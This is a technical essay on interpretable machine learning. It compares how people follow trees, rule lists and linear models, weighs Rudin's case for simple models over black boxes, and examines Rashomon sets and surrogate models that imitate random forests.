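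Changing the value of the feature at a tree's root doesn't always change the prediction. In the re-arrest tree, reducing a 22-year-old's priors from five to three crosses the root's cut-off, but the prediction is still yes. Changing the answer to the last question on the path is more likely to work, since the other answer usually leads to the opposite prediction, but the reader has to follow the whole path to find that question.

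The strategies also help explain why people forget trees. To follow a tree from memory, a person must recall each feature, its cut-off and the question that comes next, and one mistake can lead down the wrong branch. One student used a cut-off of 0.56 instead of 0.72. With a linear model, a student who remembers only that width counts against an answer and height counts for it can still make a reasonable guess.

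Rawshan and colleagues then built CoXAM, a computer model of a reader with limited memory who chooses among the strategies by weighing accuracy against time. They fitted it to each participant's answers, and its average accuracy closely matched people's across twelve conditions. On the wine data, CoXAM was right 73% of the time when it used only the direction and rough strength of each weight, and 48% when it tried to do the arithmetic. In the fitted model, about 43% of the tree group's attempted changes came from repeating an earlier one. These figures are model estimates, and nobody observed which strategies the 340 participants used.

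### The people the experiments left out

Of the 640 people they recruited, Rawshan and colleagues excluded another 300 who failed a three-question comprehension test after the tutorial. Some may have been inattentive, but others probably could not read the explanations. The accuracy figures cover only the people who passed, so they are likely too high for the general public. If trees and weights caused different numbers of people to fail, the screening could also have affected the comparison between them.

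Slack and colleagues used a looser filter, an addition question and a question about effort, and kept 93% of their participants. Slack and colleagues' 77% with trees and Rawshan and colleagues' 78.7% are therefore close but do not measure the same thing.

The other samples were mostly students. None of these experiments tested judges with a re-arrest rule or doctors with a stroke list. Experts could behave differently from students and may notice when a rule contradicts what they know, which is one of the main reasons for wanting a readable model. For example, Bastani and colleagues' tree predicted a lower diabetes risk for some older patients with high cholesterol if they also had one of several unrelated diagnoses, such as a fungal nail infection. A physician suggested that these patients had at least seen a doctor recently and might have had preventive advice. Forward simulation does not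 test for this kind of insight.

### The comparison nobody has run

None of these experiments compares all four of a sparse linear model, a CART tree, a Bayesian rule list and a CORELS list. Slack and colleagues tested trees and logistic regression but no lists. Bastani and colleagues tested a Bayesian list against a tree but included no linear model. Rawshan and colleagues used trees to represent rules in general and left lists for future work. They suggest that CoXAM could handle a list by converting it into unordered rules, but acknowledge that this would ignore differences in how hard the structures are to read. The conversion would remove the order of the rules, which caused trouble for Bastani and colleagues' students.

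The evidence about CORELS lists is therefore indirect. The diabetes list had at least six rules, while the re-arrest list has two, so a reader of the re-arrest list has far fewer chances to lose track of the order. A two-rule list may well be as easy to follow as a small tree, but these studies did not test this. They also did not test optimal trees or whole-number scores, which researchers developed partly to make models easier to use. Participants instead used greedily grown trees and unrounded weights.

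The missing experiment would also need to separate the effect of form from the effect of size. One way would be to fit all four models to the same data at similar accuracy and let their sizes differ, which would show what a user would get from each method. Another would be to write one rule in several forms, as the first section did with the re-arrest rule. Any difference in performance would then come from the form alone, but every form would have to be able to express the rule compactly.

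### Language models as stand-in readers

Experiments with people are slow and expensive, so some researchers instead give explanations to a language model and count how often it predicts the black box's output. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (Poché, Jourdan and colleagues, 2026) tests whether this works, using four language models in place of people. The black boxes are text classifiers, such as one that predicts a person's occupation from a short biography.

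The classifier was wrong in half of the test cases, so a reader who ignored it and always gave the true label would score 50%. Language models scored above 70% on several datasets when given only a description of the task and the names of the classes, with none of the classifier's predictions and no explanation. A reader who matched the classifier on every case it got right would still have to match 40% of its errors to reach 70%, since 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.7. The language models therefore made many of the same mistakes as the classifier.

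Adding explanations changed the scores only slightly for three of the four language models. Telling a language model to imitate the classifier generally made its predictions worse. Poché and colleagues infer that the language models mostly solved the original task from prior knowledge and made little use of the explanations. The gains from explanations were clearest on emotion labels that are hard to tell apart, such as anger and annoyance.

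Poché and colleagues show that the obvious remedy, renaming the classes "Class 0" and "Class 1", creates a new problem. They tested an explanation that only names the predicted class, so when the classifier predicted Class 0 for a surgeon, the explanation was "surgeon". This gave no information about how the classifier works, but it beat every real explanation method because it let the language model work out which label stood for which occupation.

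The language models that Poché and colleagues tested had at most 15 billion parameters and did not reason step by step before answering, so the results may not carry over to today's strongest models. Stronger models might follow an explanation more carefully, but they would also know more about the task in advance. Poché and colleagues also did not test trees, lists or weighted sums of table columns. A made-up task like Lage and colleagues' aliens would remove most of the prior knowledge from a test of those forms.

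Even then, a language model could follow the explanations better than people do. A strong one would probably apply a seven-line rule list without error, so it would not make the mistake about order that 35% of Bastani and colleagues' students made. The test is meant to find where people go wrong. CoXAM suits this purpose better because it has an explicit memory limit and makes errors of its own, but Rawshan and colleagues had to fit it to human answers first. They recommend it for generating hypotheses about how people will misread an explanation, and still expect researchers to test those hypotheses on real users.

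## Accuracy against black-box models, and how many simple models fit equally well

A model that people can follow is still a poor choice if a black box predicts much better. Cynthia Rudin, who helped to develop SLIM, Bayesian rule lists, CORELS and GOSDT, argues that this seldom happens when the data are a table of meaningful features. Her case in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* has three premises:

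1. Explanations of black boxes are imperfect and sometimes misleading.
2. On many tables, a simple model is about as accurate as a black box.
3. If accuracy is equal, a high-stakes decision should rest on the model whose reasons people can check.

If all three hold, courts, hospitals and lenders should use simple models instead of explaining black boxes.

### Imperfect explanations

Rudin argues that a surrogate that matched the black box in every case would make the black box unnecessary, and that any other surrogate gives some wrong explanations.

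Anyone who can run both models can spot the cases where their predictions differ. It is harder to notice when the models agree for different reasons, which Rudin treats as the more important problem. Her example is ProPublica's approximation to COMPAS, where the approximation relied on race.

This argument covers only explanations that model the whole black box. A minimal sufficient reason guarantees one prediction without reproducing the rest of the model, so it can be exact and still short. However, it may leave out what the user wants to know. Rudin also criticizes explanations for being incomplete, using the example of saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that most affect a classifier's output. For one photograph of a dog, the maps for "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute" look almost the same, so they can't explain why the output was one and not the other.

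Some of Rudin's objections would apply even to an exact explanation. COMPAS does not consider how serious the current charge is, so a judge has to allow for that separately, and she suspects that many judges don't know this. If clerks mistype 1% of answers, 73% of COMPAS's 130-answer forms contain at least one mistake, compared with 3% for a rule with three inputs. But a published model with 130 inputs would have just as many mistakes, because they result from the number of inputs.

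### Rudin's evidence on accuracy

Rudin limits the accuracy premise to tables whose columns already mean something, such as age or number of priors. She accepts that the choice of algorithm matters for raw images and sound.

Much of Cynthia Rudin's evidence comes from her own projects. When she worked on predicting failures in New York's electricity grid, the algorithms' predictive performance differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. Reading the models exposed false assumptions and problems in the data, and fixing these improved the predictions significantly. In a 2018 contest run by the credit-scoring company FICO, entrants had to build a black box and then explain it, but interpretable models predicted just as well.

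Rudin adds that published comparisons exaggerate the differences between algorithms, because researchers tune their own method more carefully than the baselines and reviewers often reject papers that report small gains. The same incentives affect papers about simple models. For example, Wang and Rudin found that their falling rule lists beat a CART model, but they do not describe tuning the CART model.

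Results on single datasets are mixed. CORELS lists were as accurate as random forests at predicting re-arrest, while the single Bayesian rule list for stroke had an AUC 0.018 lower than the random forest's. A fair test of whether simple models can match black-box models needs many datasets.

### Recent benchmarks

In *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026) compared interpretable models on 216 real datasets, 79 of which had yes/no outcomes. They tested seven methods on those 79, including logistic regression, greedy decision trees, GOSDT and explainable boosting machines (EBMs). EBMs replace each weight in a linear model with a learned curve and can add terms for pairs of features.

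They split each dataset four times, each time using half the cases for training, a quarter for tuning and a quarter for testing. They limited greedy trees to a depth of six to keep them readable. Their main measure was the F1 score, which is high only if a model finds most positive cases and raises few false alarms.

EBMs performed slightly better than the other methods on yes/no outcomes, and naive Bayes, which treats each feature as independent evidence, did badly. Statistical tests did not clearly rank the other five methods. Billa and colleagues then tried to predict which method would do better from properties such as a dataset's size and class balance, and mostly failed. They recommend training several models and comparing them. If a weighted sum and a tree perform equally well, the choice between them can depend on which gives better explanations.

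The methods did differ when the outcome was a number. EBMs performed best, and linear regression and the lasso were near the bottom. Linear models probably compare better on yes/no outcomes because a prediction only has to fall on the right side of a cut-off, so a straight line can classify well even where the true relationship is curved.

GOSDT's trees were much smaller than greedy trees, but they had slightly lower F1 scores and took about a hundred times as long to train. Van der Linden and colleagues, however, found optimal trees more accurate than greedy ones at the same depth. The results may differ because of the measure, since GOSDT minimises the number of errors, while F1 depends on how well a model finds positive cases even when they are rare. Consistent with this, Billa and colleagues found GOSDT especially sensitive to class imbalance.

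These results don't directly test the accuracy premise, because the benchmark contains no black-box models. The strongest black-box models for tables include boosted trees, which add up many small trees that each correct the errors of the ones before. Tabular foundation models, such as TabPFN, are newer. They are neural networks trained in advance on very large numbers of artificial tables, and they can make predictions on a new table without further training. TabPFN's developers reported in *Nature* in 2025 that it beat tuned boosted trees by a wide margin on tables of up to 10,000 cases.

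Many of the datasets used to test sparse models are that small, so Rudin's premise now has to hold against a stronger black box than when she wrote. But an average gain over many datasets doesn't show that a black box would do better on a particular one. On the re-arrest data it might gain little, because age and criminal history predict re-arrest only to a limited extent.

### Rules written by a language model

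Baker (2025), in *It's 2025*, tested another alternative to the usual simple models, a set of rules that a language model writes in plain English. One model, the overseer, rewrites the rules after seeing a few cases they got right and a few they got wrong. A cheaper model then applies the rules to each case. The process stops after three rounds without improvement on validation data, and the final prediction is a majority vote of three such rule sets.

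Baker disguised well-known data so that the language models could not rely on memory, presenting Titanic passengers as patients receiving a medical treatment and breast tumours as exoplanets. On five of six small datasets, the vote beat all the baselines, which included logistic regression, a decision tree, a Bayesian rule list, CORELS and an EBM. On the Titanic data, its reported accuracy was 78%, against 77% for the EBM, 73% for logistic regression and 71% for CORELS.

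The baseline figures look wrong, however. One artificial dataset has no noise and a straight-line boundary between the classes, which is ideal for logistic regression, yet logistic regression scores only 68%. The Bayesian rule list scores 15% on credit data. Reversing its predictions would give 85%, better than any method in the study. Tiny test samples or programming errors are more likely causes than real weaknesses in the models, so the study is poor evidence about how the four simple models compare.

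The approach is also only partly interpretable. People can read the rules, but they can't see how the language model that applies them does so, or be sure that it follows them exactly.

### From equal accuracy to a mandate

Rudin suggests that a mandate could bar black boxes from certain high-stakes decisions when an interpretable model performs equally well. A weaker version would require organisations that introduce black boxes to also report the accuracy of interpretable methods. The weaker version looks easier to enforce and would produce the evidence needed to apply the stronger one.

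Saying that two models fit equally well requires choosing how large a difference in accuracy to ignore. For the stroke models, the AUC gap means that the random forest would correctly rank about 18 more of every 1,000 pairs of patients than the rule list would. Whether a readable model is worth that loss depends on how the hospital uses the ranking, so it can't be decided from a benchmark.

Companies that sell predictions would lose income if their models were public. Rudin proposes paying developers a lump sum instead, and concedes that applying the mandate too broadly could discourage industry from taking part.

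Another objection is that people can game a published model. She replies that a good model rewards real improvement, so raising a credit score should mean becoming more creditworthy. Her reply holds only when the features affect the outcome, because a feature that merely predicts the outcome can change while the risk stays the same.

### Many models with nearly the same accuracy

Rudin also offers a reason to expect accurate simple models in many fields, based on the Rashomon set. In Akira Kurosawa's film *Rashomon*, witnesses give conflicting accounts of one event, and Leo Breiman used the name for the way that very different models can fit the same data about equally well. *Computing the Collection of Good Models for Rule Lists* uses this definition:

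$$\mathcal{R}_\varepsilon = \{\,h \in \mathcal{H} \;:\; L(h) \le L(h^*) + \varepsilon\,\}.$$

Here $\mathcal{H}$ is a class of models, $L$ is the share of training cases that a model gets wrong, $h^*$ is the best model and $\varepsilon$ is the margin. Research on trees usually replaces $L$ with an objective $C$ that also penalises leaves, and makes the margin relative:

$$C(T) \le (1+\varepsilon)\,C(T^*).$$

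If the best value is 0.35 and $\varepsilon = 0.03$, the relative definition admits trees with values up to 0.3605, while adding $\varepsilon$ to the best value would admit models up to 0.38.

The twelve people from the section on trees show how different the members of a set can be. The re-arrest tree that CART built for them has four leaves and no errors, and no tree has a lower objective. But this tree also has four leaves and no errors:

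```
age under 30?
    yes: priors over 1?
             yes: predict YES
             no:  predict NO
    no:  priors over 3?
             yes: predict YES
             no:  predict NO
```

The trees disagree about anyone aged 25 to 29 with two or three priors, and the data contain no such person. For a 27-year-old with two priors, the re-arrest tree predicts no and this one predicts yes. Both are certifiably optimal, so a certificate of optimality cannot determine which is right.

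Sometimes the choice of model affects only the explanation. A third tree tests "priors over 3", then "priors over 1", and age last. It makes the same predictions as the re-arrest tree, but reaches "no" for a 30-year-old with one prior without unnecessarily testing age.

### Why a large set might contain a simple model

Limited data cannot separate models that are almost equally good. If two equally good models disagree on 100 of 1,000 test cases, chance alone will typically make their accuracies differ by about one percentage point. Rudin argues that many different models therefore count as accurate, and that if this set is large and diverse enough, it probably contains functions that a simpler model can approximate well, so the simpler model belongs to the set too.

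A large set of models that fit about equally well can still be a tiny share of all possible models. Heile, McTavish and colleagues (2026), in *From Rashomon Theory to PRAXIS*, cite an estimate that even sets with a margin of five percentage points make up only about $10^{-37}$ per cent of the models considered. A simple model picked at random would almost never be in such a set, so the argument that a large set probably contains a simple model depends on good complex models having simple approximations. That is more plausible when outcomes are noisy, because the extra detail in a complex model then mostly fits chance variation. Babbar and colleagues cite proofs that competitive simple models exist for some noisy tables. In her version of the argument, Rudin says that such models are likely to exist.

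Rudin measures the margin from the accuracy of boosted trees, whereas the programs that list all near-optimal trees measure it from the accuracy of the best tree. A thousand trees within 1% of the best tree could all be five points less accurate than boosted trees, so a long list of near-optimal trees is not evidence for her accuracy premise. It does show that the chosen tree gives only one of many possible explanations.

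### Counting the good rule lists

The 2022 paper on rule lists extends CORELS to return every list within the margin instead of a single best one. On the re-arrest data, with at most two rules and a default, the extended method found 23,354 lists in about 1,000 seconds, while an earlier method found 40 in 6,000 seconds.

That count uses a margin of 15 percentage points, which is too wide for the count to mean much. Even predicting "no" for everyone would fall within it, since that was only about 12 points less accurate than the CORELS lists in Angelino and colleagues' tests.

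For a margin of one point, *Computing the Collection of Good Models for Rule Lists* reports that at least one list in the set contradicts the optimal list for 29% of people. The single list that differs most from the optimal one disagrees with it on 11% of people. If that list is one point less accurate, the optimal list is right for about 6 of those 11 percentage points and the other list for about 5, so the optimal list does only slightly better than chance on the people they disagree about.

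The paper also prints two lists with accuracies of 62.5% and 60.9%:

```
if any juvenile felonies and current charge is a felony, predict yes
else if no juvenile misdemeanours and priors over 3, predict yes
else predict no
```

```
if male and any juvenile crimes, predict yes
else if age 18-20 and no priors, predict yes
else predict no
```

The two lists disagree about 32.5% of people. The first predicts that a 40-year-old with five priors and a clean juvenile record will reoffend, and the second predicts that he won't. For a 19-year-old with no record, the predictions are reversed. Each list looks like a reasonable account of why people reoffend, and someone who saw only one might believe it. But both are several points less accurate than the best lists, and near-optimal lists disagree less than these two do.

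### Which features the good trees need

With ten features and a depth limit of four, there can be more than $10^{12}$ near-optimal trees. *SORTeD Rashomon Sets of Sparse Decision Trees* (Arslan, van der Linden and colleagues, 2025) presents SORTD, an algorithm that produces the best trees first, so users can stop when they have enough instead of listing them all. SORTD keeps a sorted list of subtrees for each side of a split. If the left subtrees have objective values of 0.10 and 0.40 and the right ones 0.10 and 0.32, where lower is better, the combined trees come out in the order 0.20, 0.42, 0.50 and 0.72.

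They then measured how much the good trees depend on each feature by removing it, searching again and recording how much the objective values rose. On the re-arrest data, removing "priors over 3" raised the objective values noticeably. A feature that one tree uses heavily can score low on this test if other trees do as well without it.

To test whether a few trees are enough for this analysis, Arslan and colleagues drew 20 bootstrap samples from each of 29 datasets. Each sample has as many rows as the original data, drawn with replacement, so some rows repeat and others are left out. The team compared the results from the best 100 trees, and from the best tree alone, with those from the best 10,000.

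| Agreement with the best 10,000 trees | Best tree alone | Best 100 trees |
|---|---|---|
| Top five features: overlap of at least 0.8 | 19 of 29 datasets | 26 of 29 |
| Full ranking: Kendall's τ of at least 0.7 | 5 of 29 datasets | 17 of 29 |

The overlap is the number of features in both top-five lists divided by the number in at least one of them. Lists that share four features score only 0.67, so 0.8 is a demanding standard. Kendall's τ is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones.

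The best tree therefore identifies the few important features fairly well but ranks them poorly. Arslan and colleagues measured importance by searching again after removing each feature, so reading importance off a printed tree is probably even less reliable.

PRAXIS, an algorithm by Heile and colleagues, gives up the guarantee of finding every near-optimal tree in order to run faster. For each possible question, it quickly builds one good subtree for each answer and discards the question if the subtrees' combined objective value exceeds the margin. On a dataset with 5,000 cases and 472 yes/no features, PRAXIS took 35 seconds and SORTD took more than 34 hours. On all 22 datasets where Heile and colleagues could check the result, PRAXIS found at least 98% of the near-optimal trees on average.

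The missing trees matter for claims about every accurate tree. For example, a search has to find all the accurate trees to show that they all need prior offences. A single accurate tree without race is enough to show that accuracy doesn't require race, and PRAXIS would probably find one if many exist.

Some datasets have very few near-optimal models. Babbar and colleagues counted near-optimal falling trees on 21 datasets and found only one on nine of them, but an average of 1,248 on the re-arrest data. The contrast arises partly because their margin is relative to the best tree's error. A 1% margin allows about three extra errors per 1,000 cases if the best tree is wrong on 33% of them, but only 0.3 if it is wrong on 3%. The largest sets of near-optimal trees came from data with error rates near 30%, as Rudin's argument would also lead one to expect, although some equally difficult datasets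 had only a handful.

### Refitting on slightly different data

Researchers usually test stability by refitting a model on overlapping parts of the same data. Any two training sets share eight ninths of their cases in ten-fold cross-validation and three quarters in five-fold. Bootstrapping is a harsher test, since each sample contains only about 63% of the original cases.

The two-rule re-arrest list was the same in all ten folds, and CORELS returned just two similar lists when it had more features. The Bayesian stroke lists also overlapped from fold to fold. These are good results, but the CORELS test had coarse features and a penalty that kept the lists short, so there were few serious alternatives. CORELS's certificate of optimality removes variation from an incomplete search, but not variation from the data.

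A list can also be stable without being the only good one. CORELS always returns the list with the lowest objective, so it can return the same list in every fold even when other lists that are one point worse give different predictions for 29% of people.

CART has an extra source of instability, because a different question at the root changes everything below it. Among the twelve people, removing any one person leaves "priors over 3" at the root. But if both the 30-year-old and the 35-year-old are removed, the impurity total is 2.67 for "priors over 3" and 1.71 for "priors over 1", so CART starts with "priors over 1". The resulting tree predicts yes for everyone under 40 with at least two priors, which is wrong for both of the people removed.

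Twelve people are very few, but groups far down a tree can be just as small in a larger dataset. The number of near-optimal trees also varies with the sample. Babbar and colleagues found an average of 1,248 falling trees for re-arrest across five random training sets, with a standard error of 962.

The lasso can select different features in different samples when features are correlated. Suppose two standardised features have correlations of 0.30 and 0.28 with a numerical outcome and 0.9 with each other. With a squared-error loss and any $\lambda$ from 0.10 up to 0.30, the lasso gives the stronger feature a weight and sets the other to zero. In a sample of 500 cases, chance reverses the order of the two correlations about 15% of the time, and the lasso then keeps the other feature. Two separate samples would therefore lead to different selections about a quarter of the time, though the two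 models would make similar predictions.

Rudin makes the same point about linear models in reply to people who criticise only trees for instability. She suspects that a large Rashomon set causes the instability, which she regards as an advantage. If many trees are equally accurate, an expert can choose the one that makes most sense or add requirements without losing accuracy. The neurologists used this freedom when they added requirements to the seizure score, although the score lost some accuracy.

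Her reply suits the person who chooses the model better than the people assessed with it. The prediction for the 27-year-old with two priors depends on which of two equally accurate trees an expert prefers. An expert with a list of near-optimal trees could at least check which people get the same prediction from all of them and treat the others as cases the data do not settle.

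## Using the simple models to explain a black box

An organisation may keep its black box even where a simple model would be about as accurate, and sometimes the black box is better. A tree, a rule list or a sparse linear model can then serve as a surrogate.

### Training an imitation

Building a surrogate takes four steps:

1. Run the black box on the training cases and record its predictions.
2. Put those predictions in the outcome column in place of the real outcomes.
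3. Fit the simple model to the new column in the usual way.
4. Run both models on held-out cases and measure how often they agree.

*Concept Tree* (2019) follows these steps with a random forest of 200 trees as the black box and repeats them over five folds. The held-out cases matter because a tree can memorise a forest's predictions on the training rows just as it can memorise real outcomes. The method doesn't require access to the black box's internals, so it also works on a secret model whose predictions are available.

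If $h$ is the black box and $\mathcal{G}$ is a class of simple models, the aim is

$$\min_{g \in \mathcal{G}}\; L(g,h) + \lambda R(g),$$

where $L$ measures how much the two models disagree and $R$ measures the size of the simple one. The real outcomes do not appear in this formula.

Fidelity therefore only loosely limits a surrogate's accuracy. Suppose a black box is right about 70 of 100 people, and its surrogate makes the same yes/no prediction for 90 of them. For each of the other ten, exactly one model is right. The surrogate could be right about all ten or none, so its accuracy could be anywhere from 60% to 80%. At 80%, it would be more accurate than the black box but would still misrepresent the black box's predictions for ten people.

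A surrogate can also have high fidelity without explaining anything. If a black box predicts no for 95 people in 100, a surrogate that always predicts no has 95% fidelity. Researchers often use the F1 score instead, with the black box's predictions in place of the real outcomes. This surrogate would have an F1 score of 0.

Two models can also agree on predictions while using different features. Suppose a table records prior arrests and prior convictions, and people with many of one nearly always have many of the other. A forest could rely on arrests and its surrogate on convictions. They would agree about almost everyone in the table, but the surrogate would be a poor guide to how the forest treats someone with many arrests and no convictions.

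Researchers can check for this in several ways. In *Visual Exploration of Machine Learning Model Behavior with Hierarchical Surrogate Rule Sets*, Yuan, Barr and colleagues (2022) describe "internal fidelity", which compares how much each feature contributes to the predictions of the simple model and the black box. *A Unified Approach to Extract Interpretable Rules from Tree Ensembles* (2024) evaluates rules that imitate a forest by the share of the forest's trees that have at least one complete path among the rules, and by the share that have at least one condition among them.

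If the re-arrest tree were part of a forest, the rule "priors over 3" would count towards both measures, because that condition is a complete path in the tree. The rule "priors over 3 and age under 25" would count only towards the measure for conditions. Both measures are lenient, since one shared path or condition is enough for a whole tree to count.

### Asking the black box for more labels

Bastani and colleagues, who found that students followed a tree better than a rule list, also compared how well the two forms imitate a black box. Their tree-learning algorithm addresses the shortage of data caused by dividing the training cases at every question. With the 404 patients in their diabetes training set, five successive even splits would leave about 13 patients in each group.

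A black box can label both real and invented patients. Bastani and colleagues first estimate how the feature values are distributed. Then, at each node of the tree, they invent 1,000 patients who would reach that node, label them with the black box and choose the question that gives the lowest Gini impurity.

Breiman and Shang's "born-again" trees of 1996 also used invented cases, but drew them from the whole population and threw away those that did not reach the node in question. If only one case in 100 reaches that node, the method needs 100,000 draws to keep 1,000.

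Bastani and colleagues prove that their tree converges to the one that greedy learning would build from unlimited data as the number of invented cases grows. This doesn't guarantee high fidelity, because a greedy tree of limited size may not be able to imitate the black box closely.

They compared their trees with CART on twelve problems and had higher fidelity on all of them. This table gives F1 scores for the six classification problems:

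| Data and black box | Black box against real outcomes | New tree against black box | CART against black box |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer, forest | 0.966 | 0.957 | 0.945 |
| Breast cancer, neural network | 0.951 | 0.956 | 0.949 |
| Skin disease, forest | 0.994 | 0.970 | 0.967 |
| Skin disease, neural network | 0.988 | 0.997 | 0.964 |
| Prostate cancer, forest | 0.749 | 0.900 | 0.818 |
| Prostate cancer, neural network | 0.723 | 0.842 | 0.820 |

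Half of the gains are about one point or less. The largest is on the prostate data, probably because the extra labels help more when there are only 97 patients. The test set drawn from those patients is also very small, so the size of that gain is uncertain.

On the diabetes data, Bastani and colleagues' 31-node tree had substantially higher fidelity than a rule list from Yang and colleagues' program. Lakkaraju and colleagues' decision-set algorithm could not handle the 384 features. On the pole-balancing controller, the tree beat both the list and the decision set by a wider margin. Bastani and colleagues suggest this was because the tree used four numerical features, while the other two methods needed 28 yes/no columns and may have overfitted. The comparison therefore partly measures how much worse a method does when its cut-offs are chosen in advance.

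They also tested stability by extracting ten trees and measuring how often two trees had the same feature and cut-off in the same position. With 20,000 invented cases per question, the average was 0.67, compared with 0.25 for born-again trees. With 2,000 cases, it was 0.52 against 0.22. They did not report this measure for CART. Even at 0.67, about a third of the questions changed from one tree to the next, so a reader should not put much weight on a single question in a single tree.

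### When the black box is a poor model

The diabetes forest had an F1 score of only 0.24 against the real outcomes. That is barely better than a rule that flagged every patient, which would score about 0.21 because about 12% of the patients had diabetes.

Bastani, Kim and Bastani (2017) argue in *Interpretability via Model Extraction*, a shorter workshop version, that a closer approximation is a better interpretation even when the black box performs badly. That is right if the aim is to find faults in the black box, but a tree that closely imitates this forest is weak evidence about diabetes. The tree gave older patients with a fungal nail infection a lower risk, and Bastani and colleagues had to check the patient records to learn that the pattern was real.

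The workshop version tests surrogate trees on a forest with a planted fault. The forest had to predict whether breast cancer would return within 24 months, and its data wrongly included a column giving the time until the cancer returned. The seven-node surrogate trees used that column in all ten repetitions and put it at the root in six. A developer who read any one of the trees could have spotted the mistake.

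Surrogate trees miss smaller effects more easily. Gender was an input to forests that predicted students' grades, and it appeared in seven of ten surrogate trees. In those seven cases, the forests' average predictions for male and female students differed by 0.31 to 0.70 points out of 20. In the other three, they differed by 0.11 to 0.32 points. These gaps may partly reflect other features that differ between the groups, but a surrogate that left out gender did not prove that the forest treated the groups alike.

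### Twelve methods on random forests

In a later and much larger comparison, *Interpreting Random Forests*, Mairhöfer, Krause and colleagues (2026) tested twelve ways of turning a forest into something readable, on eleven simulations and 67 public datasets. They ran each simulation 100 times and used ten-fold cross-validation on the real data. Most of the tree methods had to keep at least 10% of the training cases in every leaf, which limits a tree to ten leaves.

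Nine of the methods learn from the forest's predictions. They include a linear model, CART, CTree (which chooses features by statistical tests) and several methods that combine many rules. The other three use the forest's own trees. MRT picks the tree most like the rest, ART builds a small new tree similar to the forest's trees, and inTrees extracts rules from their paths, simplifies them and arranges the best into a rule list.

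One of the nine, Surrogate Locally-Interpretable Models (SLIM), grows a tree and fits a separate model without interactions, such as a weighted sum, in each leaf. It is unrelated to Ustun and Rudin's SLIM (Supersparse Linear Integer Models), which learns whole-number points.

No method was best for every purpose. The table shows the leaders on the real datasets:

| Aim | Numerical outcomes (28 datasets) | Classification (39 datasets) |
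|---|---|---|
| Match the forest's predictions | SLIM (surrogate version) | inTrees, then CTree and CART |
| Use the same features as the forest | MRT, then SIRUS (a weighted set of rules) | MRT, then inTrees |
| Stay small | ART | ART and CTree |
| Predict the real outcomes | SLIM (surrogate version) | inTrees |

For numerical outcomes, SLIM came closest to the forest's predictions on 23 of the 28 datasets. The linear model was among the three best on 14 datasets but beat SLIM on only three. In simulations where each feature had a separate, linear effect, the linear model was one of the two closest. Mairhöfer and colleagues recommend the linear model whenever it does about as well as SLIM, because a single set of weights is easier to explain than a different set in each of SLIM's leaves.

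SLIM's lead is less impressive after accounting for size. The study measured a tree's size by its number of splits, which excludes the weights in SLIM's leaves. The linear surrogates were not always small either, with a median of up to 77 weights in the simulations.

Mairhöfer and colleagues did not test linear surrogates on classification tasks, so their study doesn't show how well sparse logistic regression imitates a forest's yes/no predictions. On those tasks, a rule list did best on average. CART was strongest on the 13 largest classification datasets, CTree on the 13 with the fewest features and inTrees on the 13 smallest. The researchers call these patterns merely descriptive. CART was also among the fastest methods to fit, but its trees were not pruned, which may have hurt its results.

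inTrees agreed best with the forests, even though it chooses its rules by how well they predict the real outcomes rather than the forests' predictions. Two models that predict the outcome well will often agree.

A method could match the forest's predictions closely and still use different features. In a simulation where the outcome was an exclusive-or of two features, the RuleFit method matched the predictions best but differed considerably from the forest in the features it used. The linear model had the same problem in the simulations with linear effects. On the numerical datasets, by contrast, MRT was closest to the forest's use of features but matched its predictions comparatively poorly.

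In another simulation, only eight of 100 features affected the outcome. MRT typically used all 92 irrelevant features, and the linear model used about a quarter of them. Node Harvest, which averages overlapping rules, used none of them and found seven of the eight relevant ones. Mairhöfer and colleagues count irrelevant features against a method, but MRT returns an actual tree from the forest, so the forest evidently uses those features. A surrogate that drops them is therefore a less accurate description of the forest, although it describes the data better.

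The study has other limits. Node Harvest produced results on only 13 of the 28 numerical datasets, and some other methods crashed or ran for more than 24 hours. Mairhöfer and colleagues mostly used default settings, and their main charts rank the methods without showing how far ahead the winner was.

### What each form distorts

Each kind of surrogate makes a typical error, because it has to force the black box's behaviour into its own form.

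**Weighted sums** lose interactions. Suppose a black box adds 40 points to a person's risk if features A and B are both present, and nothing otherwise. If the four combinations are equally common, the closest weighted sum gives 20 points each to A and B and subtracts 10:

| Features present | Black box | Linear surrogate |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | −10 |
| A only | 0 | 10 |
| B only | 0 | 10 |
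| Both | 40 | 30 |

This surrogate accounts for two thirds of the variation in the black box's output, but its weight for A is wrong for everybody. Adding A changes the black box's output by 0 points for people without B and by 40 for people with B. If the black box instead computes an exclusive-or of A and B, the best weights are both zero, and a reader would wrongly conclude that neither feature matters.

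**Decision trees** approximate slopes with steps. Suppose a black box predicts a risk of 10% for people with no priors and adds five percentage points for each prior, up to 55% for nine. If each number of priors is equally common, the best tree with one question predicts 20% for people with up to four priors and 45% for the rest. In the tree, a fifth prior raises the risk by 25 points and the first four make no difference, although every prior counts the same in the black box.

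A bigger tree has smaller steps but is harder to read. Yuan and colleagues note that trees may need to be so deep to imitate a complex model that people can no longer understand them.

A rule list's default rule can hide cases where the list matches the black box poorly. *Forest-ORE* (Haddouchi and Berrado, 2024) extracted small sets of rules from forests on 36 datasets and added a default for cases that no rule covered. The rules covered about 95% of cases and agreed with the forest on about 95% of those, but agreement was only about 55% on the cases left to the default.

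Overall fidelity would then be about 93%, which would hide the problem. The uncovered cases may well be the unusual ones that people most want explained. Their method produces an unordered set, but it has the same kind of default as a list. STEL, an ordered list tested on the same datasets, left about 18% of cases to its default, although its predictions for those cases matched the forest more often.

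A rule list can classify every case correctly and still leave some unexplained. On an artificial exclusive-or problem, STEL produced a fully accurate list with two rules for the yes-cases and a default for the no-cases. About half of the cases fell under the default, which has no conditions to explain the classification.

Haddouchi and Berrado also consider it more useful to imitate the forest where it is right. Their rules agreed with it on 97% of the covered cases that it classified correctly, so they agreed less often on its mistakes. But for someone checking a forest for faults, it is more useful to have rules that reproduce its mistakes.

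### Certificates and exact copies

The solvers for optimal trees and rule lists can also learn surrogates. As *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* points out, the user only has to replace the real labels with the black box's outputs. The certificate of optimality then applies to the surrogate's fidelity to the black box.

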